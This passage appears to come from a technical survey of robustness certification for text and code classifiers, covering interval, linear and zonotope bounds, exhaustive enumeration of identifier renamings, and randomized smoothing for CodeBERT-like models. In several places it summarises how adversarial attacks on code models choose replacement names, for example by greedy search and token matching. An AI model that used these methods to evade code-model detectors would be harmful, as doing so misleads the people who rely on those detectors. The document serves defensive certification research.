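| Model and specification | Ordinary training | HotFlip | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, deletions and synonyms | 4.6 / 68.9 | 4.3 / 74.6 | 72.5 / 77.0 |
| LSTM, duplications and synonyms | 0.5 / 55.1 | 0.0 / 62.0 | 55.4 / 64.0 |
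| LSTM, deletions and duplications | 1.2 / 65.2 | 0.0 / 68.7 | 69.4 / 74.6 |
| Tree-LSTM, deletions and synonyms | 4.1 / 33.8 | 1.6 / 38.4 | 30.9 / 41.9 |
| Tree-LSTM, duplications and synonyms | 0.0 / 17.9 | 0.0 / 29.0 | 17.1 / 37.6 |
| Tree-LSTM, deletions and duplications | 0.0 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 32.1 | 19.2 / 40.0 |

The LSTM with ordinary training was robust and correct on 68.9% of sentences in the first row, but ARC could prove this for only one in fifteen of them. ARC's usefulness therefore depends on training the network with it, which lowered the LSTM's accuracy on unchanged sentences from 84.6% to between 80.2% and 82.6%.

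Larger specifications loosened the bounds. For the LSTM trained on duplications and synonyms, certified accuracy fell from 63.7% with one use of each to 41.7% with five. With five, a sentence had up to about 10¹⁰ versions, too many to enumerate. Accuracy under HotFlip was 67.6%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 41.7% and 67.6%. Certifying the whole test set took an average of 3.6 minutes on one graphics processor.

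ARC also did well when the specification allowed only synonym substitutions. On whole film reviews with up to two substitutions, it reached a certified accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 64.8% for a network trained by the method of Jia and colleagues. Part of this gain comes from ARC's narrower training target, since Jia and colleagues train against any number of substitutions. Training with ASCC, which uses gradients to search for the worst mixture of synonyms, gave a higher exhaustive accuracy than ARC (80.8% against 78.2%) but a certified accuracy of zero.

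Two more comparisons used sentences with up to three substitutions. Zhang and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 44.5% and an exhaustive accuracy of 76.5% for the convolutional network of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues. Their own LSTM reached 73.3% and 77.9% respectively. The two networks were therefore about equally robust, but the LSTM's robustness was much easier to prove.

The other comparison was with POPQORN, which bounds an LSTM with sloping planes instead of boxes. On a network trained with ARC, ARC certified 67% of the first 100 test sentences and POPQORN certified 22%, although POPQORN crashed on 45%. On a network with ordinary training, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC only 5%. Sloping bounds can therefore prove far more about networks not trained for certification, which include most existing code models. However, POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, while ARC took 0.17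 seconds.

### From parse trees to syntax trees

A Tree-LSTM computes a state for each word and then merges the states of neighbouring branches until it reaches the root. ARC does the same with boxes, but at each node it must cover every way to divide the changes between the two branches. If there are exactly two changes below a node, the left branch may contain none, one or both, so ARC joins three boxes. Covering these divisions makes the running time grow with the square of d₁ × … × dₙ.

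Replacing a word with a synonym changes only a leaf of the tree. Duplicating a word turns its leaf into a node with two identical leaves. Deleting a word moves its sibling up to take the parent's place, and a whole branch can disappear if it contains only stop words and the specification permits enough deletions.

The gap between certified and exhaustive accuracy was 11 to 21 points for tree models, compared with 5 to 9 for LSTMs. Joining every possible division at every node may explain part of the difference, but the tree models also had to distinguish five labels.

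In principle, the same method could work on code, though Zhang and colleagues did not try this. A parser turns every valid program into a syntax tree, in which variable names are leaves and a dead statement is a branch that the specification may add. The formulas assume two branches per node, so a program's tree would first have to be converted to that form. All occurrences of a local variable lie below the node that marks its scope, so ARC could keep one box per candidate name inside that part of the tree and join the boxes at the top, where the name no longer matters. This would take little computation for a loop counter that appears in three lines, but more for a function's parameter, which may appear almost anywhere in the tree.

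### Why attention is hard to bound

In a transformer, each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The score that token i gives to token j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √m,

where qᵢ is the query of i, kⱼ is the key of j and m is their length. Softmax turns the scores of token i into weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output for token i is the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over all tokens j, where vⱼ is the value of token j.

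Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other twice, first queries by keys and then weights by values. CodeBERT has a hidden size of 768, so it represents each token by 768 numbers in every layer. For an input of 100 tokens, the scores in one layer require 100 × 100 × 768 products, or about 7.7 million, and the weighted sums require as many again. A verifier that bounds each product separately adds a small error for each one.

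Softmax causes a further loss of precision if the verifier bounds each attention weight separately, without requiring the weights to add up to one. Suppose a token attends to three tokens and each score lies in [−1, 1]. Each weight then lies between 0.063 and 0.787. If all three values equal 1, the output must be exactly 1, but the separate intervals bound it only to [0.19, 2.36].

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, traces the difficulty to the product of queries and keys, not to softmax. He proves that finding the worst case for one attention head (one of several parallel copies of the attention calculation in a layer) is NP-hard when its query token and another token vary in boxes. If each token instead comes from an explicit list of alternatives, finding the exact worst case takes only polynomial time.

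Suppose that hⱼ measures how far the value of token j pushes the output in a chosen direction. The output in that direction exceeds a threshold λ exactly when the sum of

exp(sᵢⱼ) × (hⱼ − λ)

over all tokens j is positive. Once the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token. One can therefore choose the worst alternative for each token separately, and repeat the calculation for every alternative of the query.

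This result suits renaming, because a specification for code is a list of names. One could keep renamings consistent by adding up the terms for all occurrences of an identifier before choosing its worst name. But the result applies to one attention head whose input vectors come from a known list. After the first layer, each token's vector depends on all the others, so the possible vectors no longer form a short list.

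### Linear bounds

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification algorithm for transformers. The algorithm bounds each operation above and below by linear functions of its inputs.

ReLU shows the advantage over intervals. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). The three-name example from the interval proofs had x₁ in [0.2, 0.5], x₂ in [−0.1, 0.3] and

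margin = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3.

The first ReLU always has a positive input and changes nothing. The input of the second lies in [−0.1, 0.6], so its output is at most (6/7)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Substituting this gives

margin ≥ x₁/7 + 13x₂/7 + 0.214.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = −0.1, where it is about 0.06. This proves that the label is constant, whereas plain intervals gave a lower bound of −0.2.

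For a product xy with x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the bounds are planes. Since (x − a)(y − c) and (x − a)(d − y) cannot be negative,

cx + ay − ac ≤ xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the upper bound on their product is x. This bound is exact when y is 1 but too high by 1 when x is 1 and y is 0. A fixed formula gives these planes, while POPQORN searches for its planes by gradient descent.

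The verifier then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each quantity with a linear bound in terms of the previous layer, using a lower bound if the quantity's coefficient is positive and an upper bound if it is negative. When only the input embeddings remain, it calculates the lowest margin these bounds allow. Terms that cancel during the substitution no longer loosen the result.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, repeated the experimental set-up of Shi and colleagues, in which transformers label short reviews from Yelp and SST as positive or negative. The models had up to three layers, four heads and a hidden size of 256 for attention. The verifier searched for the largest distance that the embedding of one word could move in any direction with the label still certified. In Euclidean distance, the original linear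 bounds certified an average radius of 0.31 for the one-layer Yelp model and 0.13 for the three-layer model.

Such a radius certifies a substitution only if the new word's embedding lies inside the ball, and it also covers all the points in the ball that belong to no word. Huang, Wei and colleagues left out experiments with more than three changed words because the certified radius would have become too small for a useful comparison. Renaming one variable in a function can easily change more than three positions.

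### Zonotopes

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that uses zonotopes. A zonotope represents each number as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Linear layers preserve this form exactly. DeepT adds symbols whose combined size is limited, so it can represent balls as well as boxes.

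For example, if x = 2 + e and y = 3 − e share the symbol e, their product is 6 + e − e². The term −e² lies between −1 and 0, so one can write it as −0.5 + 0.5e′ with a new symbol e′. This gives 5.5 + e + 0.5e′, which lies in [4, 7]. The true range is [4, 6.25], and plain interval arithmetic gives [2, 12].

Attention would thus keep the symbols shared by all occurrences of a renamed variable, although each product and softmax would add new symbols and some error.

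According to *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, DeepT certified average radii 28 times as large as those of the previous best method. Huang, Wei and colleagues judge that DeepT is faster than the linear bounds of Shi and colleagues but no more precise. These assessments probably differ because Shi and colleagues offer more than one version of their method. The fully backward version is slower and tighter than the one that goes partly forward.

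DeepT was also the first method to certify transformers on long sequences in which every word could change to any of its synonyms. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on texts for which enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Enumeration would still have been feasible for these texts, but it is not for the 10²¹ renamings of a function with seven identifiers.

### The largest models in recent work

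In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) verified complete transformers with up to six layers, eight heads and a hidden size of 512. They also verified a four-layer TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. These models are larger than those of Huang, Wei and colleagues, who did not try larger pre-trained models because of the limits of current verification techniques and of the team's graphics processors.

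Both groups improved the planes for products. Each product has a second pair of valid planes, obtained from the opposite corners of the box. Any weighted average of the two upper planes is also a valid upper plane, and the same holds for the lower planes. The verifier can therefore adjust the weights by gradient descent until the margin's lower bound becomes positive. The proof is sound at every step of this search.

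The reported gains differ widely. Huang, Wei and colleagues increased the average Euclidean radius of the three-layer models by 9% on Yelp and 3% on SST, but a query at one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the original method. Liu and colleagues found radii up to 3.6 times as large for six layers, but that is the best result on any single task, and they compared their method with the partly forward version. They too changed only one word at a time, within a ball around its embedding, and kept the length of the text fixed.

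Other researchers have tightened the bounds on softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives curved bounds and tests linear versions of them on a text transformer and on image models. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bound computable from the score intervals alone, with experiments on small attention models for images. Any tighter bound must use information that the intervals omit, such as the connection between a token's score and its value.

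Two papers work with larger networks but do not certify the labels those networks predict. One, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), extends a form of zonotope towards BERT-tiny and GPT-2 to certify findings about what attention heads do. It replaces perturbation balls with sets built from paraphrases. In one experiment, two heads of BERT-tiny looked identical under a small ball but different under the paraphrase set, so the shape of the perturbation space can matter as much as its size.

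Ataei tested his bounds separately on each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a hidden size of 768, like CodeBERT. He let every token vector that a head reads move by a given fraction of its own length, and measured how far each bound exceeded the worst case he could find. The medians below give this excess as a percentage of the full range over which the head's output can move.

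| Movement of each token | Plain intervals | Linear bounds | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5% | 1,530 | 64 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 1,920 | 217 | 9.8 |

Plain intervals were useless even for the smallest movement. Linear bounds took about 0.02 seconds or less per case, while Ataei's method took a median of 22 seconds. Replacing one variable name with another would usually move the token's vector by much more than 1% of its length, so even the tightest of the three methods might give bounds that are much too loose.

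Errors also accumulate between heads. Ataei subtracted a GPT-2 layer's best linear approximation at the original input from the layer and examined the remainder. His theory predicts that bounding the layer's operations one at a time overstates the remainder's largest effect by a median factor of 140, and the measured overstatement closely followed this prediction. He leaves certification through several layers as an open problem.

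### What a proof for CodeBERT would still need

CodeBERT has twice as many layers as the largest model of Liu and colleagues and is 1.5 times as wide. It uses GELU, a smooth activation function that needs its own bounds, where their models use the simpler ReLU. Its layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, also divides by the vector's standard deviation, a step their models omit. Ataei calculates that for a hidden size of 768, bounding the variance one coordinate at a time can overstate its second-order term by a factor of 767. A proof for CodeBERT would have to include this division or replace it and retrain the model.

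Training with the bounds might help, as it did for convolutional networks and LSTMs, but the starting network's bounds would almost certainly be too loose to guide the training. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes interval methods as currently difficult to scale to large models, and uses random sampling instead.

Even a much tighter verifier would face the problem that a new name may split into more tokens, or sub-words, than the old one. For CodeBERT, this has three consequences:

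- CodeBERT adds a vector for the position to each embedding, so every token after the name has a different input even though its text is the same.
- Every token in the function has more tokens to attend to, which changes the softmax weights throughout.
- If the function was close to CodeBERT's limit of 512 tokens, the end of it no longer fits.

The transformer proofs described above put bounds on the entries of a table with one row per token, so they cannot cover rewrites that add tokens, which would need extra rows. ARC can handle added tokens because an LSTM applies the same calculation at every step and does not take positions as input. CodeBERT also lacks ARC's other advantage, that different versions of a function can share the states computed for their common beginning. In CodeBERT, each token attends to tokens on both sides, so a change at the end of a function can alter the states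 at the beginning from the first layer onwards.

The simplest solution is to permit only new names with the same number of tokens as the old one, but the certificate would then not cover a change from `n` to `buffer_length`. A more complete solution is to run a separate proof for each combination of name lengths. If names have one to four tokens and the specification allows up to two of seven identifiers to change, there are 1 + 7 × 3 + 21 × 9 = 211 combinations. At 21 seconds each, the longest time that Huang, Wei and colleagues report for the original linear bounds on a three-layer model, the proofs would take about 74 minutes per function. If all seven identifiers may change, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, and the proofs would take about four days.

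A developer could also keep the input length fixed by changing the model, for example by averaging the sub-word embeddings of each identifier so that every name takes up one position. Renaming would then change only the contents of some input rows, as the existing proofs require. The developer would have to retrain CodeBERT for this kind of input, and the certificate would apply only to the new model.

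## Exhaustive checks of combined transformations

Running the model on every member of the perturbation space avoids the difficulties that interval and linear bounds have with code. It requires no approximation inside the attention layers, and a new name may have any number of tokens. Every input is a real program with the same name at each occurrence, so a compiler can reject invalid ones beforehand. The check uses only the predicted labels, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret. The model is robust on the original program if all the labels agree, and any input with a different label is a counterexample.

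Rounding errors don't undermine the result either, if the check runs on the same software and hardware as the deployed model. But the model must always give the same answer to the same input. Code2seq, one of the models Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked, reads a random sample of paths through the syntax tree, so an exhaustive check would need a fixed rule for choosing the paths.

The only obstacle is the number of runs. A check can stop at the first wrong label, so fragile inputs often take little time, but a robust input requires every run.

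### Where enumeration stops being possible

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni calculated the size of some perturbation spaces in their 2020 paper on programmable string transformations. A 56-token sentence has at most 68,002 versions if the specification permits up to four stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions. A 300-character string has 20,252,321,116 versions if it permits up to four character deletions and one character substitution. Checking every version at 1,000 a second would take 68 seconds for the sentence and 234 days for the string.

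The two specifications allow similar numbers of edits, six and five. The difference comes from how many places each edit can apply. A sentence has only a few stop words and limited synonyms, while a character-level specification matches far more parts of the input.

Zhang and colleagues enumerated a smaller space for a character model trained on the film-review sentences of SST2. The specification allowed one swap of adjacent characters and one replacement of a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. After normal training, the model's accuracy was 36.5% under the HotFlip attack but 23.0% under enumeration. Enumeration therefore found a wrongly labelled version of more than a third of the sentences that the model still labelled correctly under HotFlip.

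### How A3T divides a specification

Enumeration can measure robustness but is too slow to repeat at every training step, so Zhang and colleagues developed A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training). It combines a search for damaging inputs, which can handle any transformation but may miss the worst case, with interval bounds, which cover every case but are loose.

A3T divides the specification S into two parts, S_search and S_abs, and treats each training text x as follows:

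1. It searches S_search(x) for versions of the text on which the model does badly.
2. Around each version z that it finds, it builds a region containing everything that S_abs can make from z.
3. It passes the region through the network with interval bounds and computes the worst-case loss.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the largest of these losses.

Insertions and deletions have to go into S_search because all members of the region in step 2 must have the same length. Substitutions preserve length, so they can go into S_abs. For example, if a specification permits two deletions and two substitutions, A3T would look for a harmful pair of deletions and then bound the effect of all permitted substitutions in the shortened text.

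### The stretched hull

The region in step 2 extends the method of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues for synonyms and typing errors to a mixture of transformations. Let z be the embeddings of the whole text, joined into one vector, and let δ be the total number of edits that S_abs permits across all its transformations. A single permitted edit i changes z to z + dᵢ. A3T takes the convex hull of the points with one edit and stretches it away from z by a factor of δ, so its corners have the form z + δdᵢ. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains those points and every straight line between any two points in the region.

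This region contains every permitted combination. Suppose that k edits change different positions, with k no larger than δ. The resulting text has the embedding

z + d₁ + … + dₖ,

which is the average of the k points z + kd₁, …, z + kdₖ. Each of these points lies on the line from z to one of the stretched corners, so their average also lies in the hull.

The number of points to compute depends on the number of single edits, not the number of combinations. If each of 100 characters has four possible substitutes, there are 400 single edits. Allowing up to three edits at once gives more than 10 million versions, but A3T still needs only the 400 differences and a larger δ.

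The stretched hull can be much tighter than a box that lets every position vary. Suppose any of ten characters can change, each change raises the same first-layer output by 1, and the specification permits two changes. The box allows all ten changes at once, so it gives a maximum increase of 10. The stretched hull gives 2, which is exact.

The hull becomes loose when edits differ in their effects. Suppose the specification permits one swap, which can raise the output by at most 3, and one substitution, which can raise it by at most 1. The true maximum increase is 4. But δ is 2, and the hull scales every edit by δ, so it contains a point with twice the effect of the most harmful swap, and the maximum over the hull is 6. Converting the region to intervals for the later layers adds the usual loss of precision.

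### Why A3T does not issue certificates

The loss A3T computes may be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss. For example, suppose the search can apply either deletion A or deletion B, optionally followed by one substitution.

| Deletion | True worst loss after a substitution | Interval bound on this loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The worst loss over the whole specification is 1.5. If the search finds only A, A3T computes 0.9, which is too low because the search missed the worse deletion. If it finds B, A3T computes 2.0, which is too high because the intervals are loose. The computed loss alone is not enough to tell which error has occurred.

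A low loss therefore proves nothing about the trained model. Zhang and colleagues train models with A3T and measure their robustness separately by enumeration. Their later method for recurrent networks, ARC, uses intervals for insertions and deletions as well, so they could certify spaces too large to enumerate.

A3T would only need a complete search to certify robustness. If it tried every member of S_search(x) and computed a sound bound for each, the largest bound would be at least the true worst loss. In the table, it would try both deletions and get 2.0. The same procedure with margins instead of losses would certify a label whenever every lower bound was positive.

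### Results by training method

Of the specifications Zhang and colleagues tested on news articles and film reviews, the one that combines a swap and a substitution on SST2 most clearly shows the trade-off between search and abstraction. Both edits preserve length, so intervals can cover them without search.

| Training of the SST2 character model | Exhaustive accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 23.0 |
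| A3T with HotFlip as the search, A3T(HotFlip) | 35.2 |
| A3T with another search, A3T(search) | 48.7 as printed |
| Abstraction alone | 47.0 |

Both versions of A3T made the model more robust than normal training did, but the exact figure for the better one is uncertain. The paper gives it as 48.7%, with an improvement of 15.7 points over normal training. But normal training reached 23.0%, and adding 15.7 points gives 38.7%. The averages in the paper's text also fit 38.7%, so 48.7% is probably a misprint.

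The text also describes the 47.0% from abstraction alone as much lower than the figures for both versions of A3T, but the table contradicts this whichever figure for A3T(search) is right. If A3T(search) reached 48.7%, abstraction alone was only 1.7 points behind it and 11.8 points ahead of A3T(HotFlip). If it reached 38.7%, abstraction alone was the most robust of the three.

The reason to prefer A3T to pure abstraction is therefore its accuracy on unchanged sentences. Abstraction alone gave the model 58.8% accuracy on these sentences, compared with 77.0% after normal training. With two labels, 58.8% is not far above guessing. About four in five of the model's correct answers stayed correct under every permitted change. A developer who looked only at exhaustive accuracy could therefore choose a model of little use on ordinary text.

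These experiments used small character models, so the percentages are no guide to how A3T would do on renamed variables.

### Enumerating the renamings of one function

For the function with seven identifiers and 1,000 candidate names for each, checking every way to rename one identifier takes seven seconds at 1,000 programs a second. A test set of 1,000 such functions takes about two hours. Allowing two renamings raises these times to almost six hours per function and eight months for the test set. Exhaustive checking is therefore easy for one renaming, but practical for two only on a few very important functions.

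A specification with fewer names can permit more renamings. The last column below gives the longest list of names per identifier that a million runs can cover. At the same speed, a million runs would take about 17 minutes for each function.

| Identifiers that may change | Programs with 1,000 names per identifier | Names per identifier with a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7,001 | 142,857 |
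| Up to two | 21,007,001 | 218 |
| Up to three | 35 billion | 30 |
| Up to seven | 10²¹ | 6 |

The last row may be more useful than it looks. A team with a naming convention could list six plausible names for each variable and get an exact certificate for every combination of those names. The certificate would not protect against an attacker, who can choose names that are not on the list.

Attackers have far more than 1,000 names to choose from. The attack on code models in *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) typically draws replacement names from 30–40% of a model's vocabulary. CodeBERT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so this would give 15,000 to 20,000 single-token names. Checking every way to rename one identifier in the function would still take only about two minutes, but renaming two would produce roughly 5 to 8 billion programs. Two-token names are too numerous to check even for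 one renaming, because pairing 15,000 tokens gives 225 million possible names for each identifier.

The tokens of a name can also depend on the text around it. For OASIS, one of the models in *Vulnerable Code Search*, a variable `x` may share a token with a preceding space in one place and with a plus sign in another. The attack looks for a new name that has a matching token in each place. An exhaustive check should start from a list of names, not tokens, and run the model's tokenizer on each complete program. Otherwise it would omit valid names that split differently.

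### What existing tools for code enumerate

No published study appears to have enumerated all the renamings in a specification for a code model. Bielik and Vechev pointed out that this was possible in some cases, but they do not appear to have done it. Several tools enumerate part of the space, though usually only a small part.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues divide their search similarly to A3T. Their algorithm can try every sequence of transformations because there are only eight transformations. The vocabulary contains thousands of names, so the algorithm approximates the search over names by using one gradient step to fill the holes in each resulting sketch. The researchers trained their models against single transformations to keep the number of sequences low.

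*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes a greedy search over names. The search takes candidate names from the programs in a public collection that are least similar to the program under attack. At each step, it applies the renaming that lowers its attack score the most, changing every occurrence of the name. If no renaming lowers the score, it still makes a change to explore other combinations, and it stops after a set number of such steps in a row.

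For the function with seven identifiers, two steps of a greedy search would need about 13,000 runs instead of 21 million, because the search never tests most pairs of renamings. Suppose the original label has a margin of 0.5. Renaming `nbits` to `buf` lowers the margin to 0.3, and renaming it to `q` lowers the margin to 0.4, so the search chooses `buf`. If the label changes only when `nbits` becomes `q` and `inverse` becomes `r`, two greedy steps will miss the counterexample, even though each step tests every individual renaming.

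The closest approach to enumeration for code models is *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned* (Wang and Wang, 2023), which studies code2vec and code2seq, two models that predict a method's name from its body. Its tool, PATIC, starts from a seed, a small group of statements that is enough to produce the model's prediction. PATIC enumerates the smallest valid edits to the seed, including new names for identifiers, and runs the model on each result. If the prediction stays the same, PATIC edits that version further. If the prediction changes, it discards that version and any others that further edits to it could produce.

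Wang and Wang justify this pruning by assuming monotonicity, meaning that once an edit has changed the prediction, moving further from the original will not change it back. PATIC relies on the same assumption when it restores the rest of the method around the seed. It searches for the most distant version that keeps the prediction and treats the programs between that version and the original as safe.

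A neural network need not be monotonic under renaming. If it were, a few runs on the most heavily edited programs would settle every program in between, and certification would take much less compute. Suppose the original program has a margin of 0.1, one renaming lowers the margin by 0.3, and another raises it by 0.4. With both renamings, the margin is 0.2 and the label stays the same. With only the first, the margin is −0.2 and the label changes. Checking only the original program and the one with both renamings would therefore certify the program despite a counterexample one edit away.

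PATIC's edits are also unsuitable as a specification for certificates. They can change the names of types and methods, and the values of constants, so an edited program may behave differently from the original. Such programs were useful to Wang and Wang, who wanted to describe the patterns a model had learned, but a robustness certificate should exclude them.

### Combining enumeration with bounds

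A verifier could adapt the complete version of A3T's search to cover two renamings without 21 million runs. It would enumerate the 7,001 programs with at most one renaming and, for each, use intervals to bound the effect of one more. Every pair of renamings would then fall inside at least one of the resulting regions. With only one edit left to bound, δ is 1, so the hull needs no stretching. Each interval proof takes about as much compute as two runs, so the proofs would take the equivalent of about 14,000 runs, plus the work of building the regions.

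The name that the verifier bounds would need as many tokens as the one it replaces, though the name that it enumerates could have any length, so pairs in which both names change length would still have to be enumerated. The saving also depends on intervals tight enough to prove robustness, which is plausible for a small network trained with them but unlikely for CodeBERT. Using slower linear bounds instead could cancel the saving. At 21 seconds per proof, the longest time for a three-layer transformer, the 7,001 proofs would take 41 hours, seven times as long as running the model on all 21 million programs.

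## Statistical certificates from hiding identifiers at random

Interval proofs and exhaustive checks certify the model itself, while randomized smoothing turns it into a new classifier that is easier to certify. The new classifier runs the model on many random variants of a program and returns the most frequent label. For renaming, each variant can hide most of the program's names. Renaming a hidden name doesn't change the variant, so certification only requires counting the variants that show that name.

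This method needs no bounds on the network's internal values, so it works with CodeBERT and much larger models. It also needs no list of candidate names.

### The vote defines a new classifier

The base model, f, is the original model. Let p(x) be the probability that f gives a particular label to a random variant of program x. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label with the highest probability.

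A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier f. If a developer builds g from CodeBERT, renaming `nbits` and `inverse` will still change CodeBERT's answer. The guarantee applies only if the developer uses g for every prediction, which means running CodeBERT many times per program. The two classifiers can also disagree about the original program, so certified accuracy must be calculated from g's labels.

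Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the method for images in 2019. Their random variants are copies of an image with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. Two similar images produce much the same noisy copies, so any model must vote similarly on both. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, restate the result. For a majority vote, the certified radius is

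σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies receive the same label, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can alter the vote.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is not well defined for the tokens that make up programs and texts. For example, adding 0.3 to the number that stands for `nbits` does not give a slightly different name. Smoothing for discrete inputs therefore needs another source of randomness, and hiding parts of the input is one of the simplest.

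### How many votes a renaming can change

Suppose a program has h names that an attacker may change. To make a variant, choose k of them at random and keep them, then replace every occurrence of the other names with one neutral token, such as `VAR`. Now suppose that the attacker renames r of the h names, which turns x into z. The certificate follows in four steps:

1. Use the same random choice of k names for x and z.
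2. If the choice includes none of the changed names, the two variants are the same text, so f gives them the same label.
3. Of the C(h, k) ways to choose k names from h, C(h − r, k) include no changed name. The probability that the choice includes at least one is therefore

   D = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k).

4. Votes can differ only in these cases, so p(z) is at least p(x) − D. If p(x) − D is greater than one half, the label keeps its majority and g(z) = g(x).

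Levine and Feizi derived this bound in 2020 for images, with hidden pixels instead of hidden names. The bound holds for any new names, even rare, misleading or ten-token ones, because it is calculated as if every vote that involves a changed name were lost.

The bound is also the best possible if one knows only p(x). Delattre and colleagues describe the general problem for discrete inputs as a fractional knapsack: find the votes that add up to p(x) before the attack and give the label the least support after it. With hiding, a variant that shows a changed name can come from x or from z but never from both, so a base model could vote for the label on all such variants of x and against it on all such variants of z. For that model, the loss is exactly D, or all of p(x) if that is smaller.

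Hiding whole identifiers also solves two problems that obstruct interval proofs for code. All occurrences of a variable are hidden or kept together, so half-renamed programs never enter the calculation. Each occurrence of a hidden name takes one token, so the name's original length is irrelevant. But the developer must hide the names before cutting the program to the model's maximum length, because a long name could otherwise push the last lines out of one version of the program and not the other.

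A program may already contain renamed variables when it reaches a defect detector. If r names were changed, a certificate for the received program that covers r renamings also covers the original, because the two programs differ in r names whichever one is the starting point.

### Estimating the vote from samples

A function with 40 names has about 848 million choices of ten names to keep. No one can run the model on every resulting variant, so p(x) has to be estimated from n random ones. The observed share of votes may exceed p(x) by chance, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound on p(x) instead.

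The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the value of p at which the chance of seeing at least the observed number of votes equals α. If all 100 variants receive the same label and α is 0.001, the bound solves

p¹⁰⁰ = 0.001,

which gives p = 0.933. If one variant out of 100 receives another label, the bound falls to 0.911.

For any given program, the random variants have at most an α chance of producing a bound above the true p(x). Setting α to 0.000001 for each of 1,000 programs makes it 99.9% certain that all their bounds hold, but lowers the bound for 100 unanimous votes from 0.933 to 0.871.

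Choosing the label and testing it on the same votes would favour labels that did well by luck, so researchers draw two separate samples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 50 variants of an image to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The paper also proposes a test that needs fewer runs but gives a weaker guarantee. The guarantee limits how often the test approves a prediction that an attack has changed across future inputs as a whole, but does not cover any particular input or class. On one set of images, the test needed one certification run instead of 1,950, but the share of certified images fell from 70% to 56%.

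### The function with seven identifiers

If all 100 variants of the function with seven identifiers receive the same label at α = 0.001, that label is safe from r renamings when 0.933 − D is greater than 0.5. The middle columns give D.

| Names kept | One renaming | Two renamings | Three renamings | Renamings certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All 7 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 3 |
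| 2 | 0.286 | 0.524 | 0.714 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.714 | 0.886 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.857 | 0.971 | 0 |

Keeping one name certifies three renamings, but only just, since 0.933 − 0.429 is 0.504 and the threshold is 0.5. With 99 votes out of 100, the result would be 0.482 and the certificate would cover only two. No number of samples can certify four renamings, because D is then 0.571 and even a unanimous vote could lose its majority.

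For the same reason, a method that keeps half or more of the names can't certify even one renaming. A method that keeps a tenth of them can certify at most six, however many names the function has.

Hiding every identifier certifies the model's prediction against all renamings. Every renamed version of a program becomes the same text, so a single run of the model determines the label without sampling error. But the model can no longer use names, which often indicate what a program does. How much accuracy it loses depends on the task.

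Sampling is unnecessary for this function. If each variant keeps one name, there are only seven variants, and a developer can run the model on all of them. If all seven vote "defective", three renamings can change at most three votes, which leaves a majority of four. This deterministic proof covers all 35 billion programs with up to three renamings from a list of 1,000 names, as well as those with names from outside the list. It applies only to the majority vote, and certifying the base model by exhaustive checking would take 35 billion runs.

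Counting all the votes also gives the exact majority, which is what the certificate covers. A deployed classifier that samples votes can only estimate that majority. For example, after three harmful renamings, four of the seven variants (57%) might still vote "defective", but a fresh sample of 100 votes would have a majority for "not defective" about 6% of the time.

### Random synonyms and random masks

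Work on code draws on text methods that differ mainly in what they randomise. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words with random synonyms from a fixed list, and its certificate covers substitutions from that list. The vote remains stable because a word and its synonym share many synonyms. If they share 90% of them, one can match the random draws so that they agree 90% of the time, which means one substitution can change at most 10% of the votes.

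Identifiers such as `nbits` have no natural list of synonyms. A developer could draw every replacement from the same long list, whatever the original name. The old and new names would then have identical lists, so no renaming could change the vote. But the model would also get no information from the original names, just as when all of them are hidden. For code, Han and colleagues chose a method between these extremes that edits random characters in the identifiers instead of hiding them.

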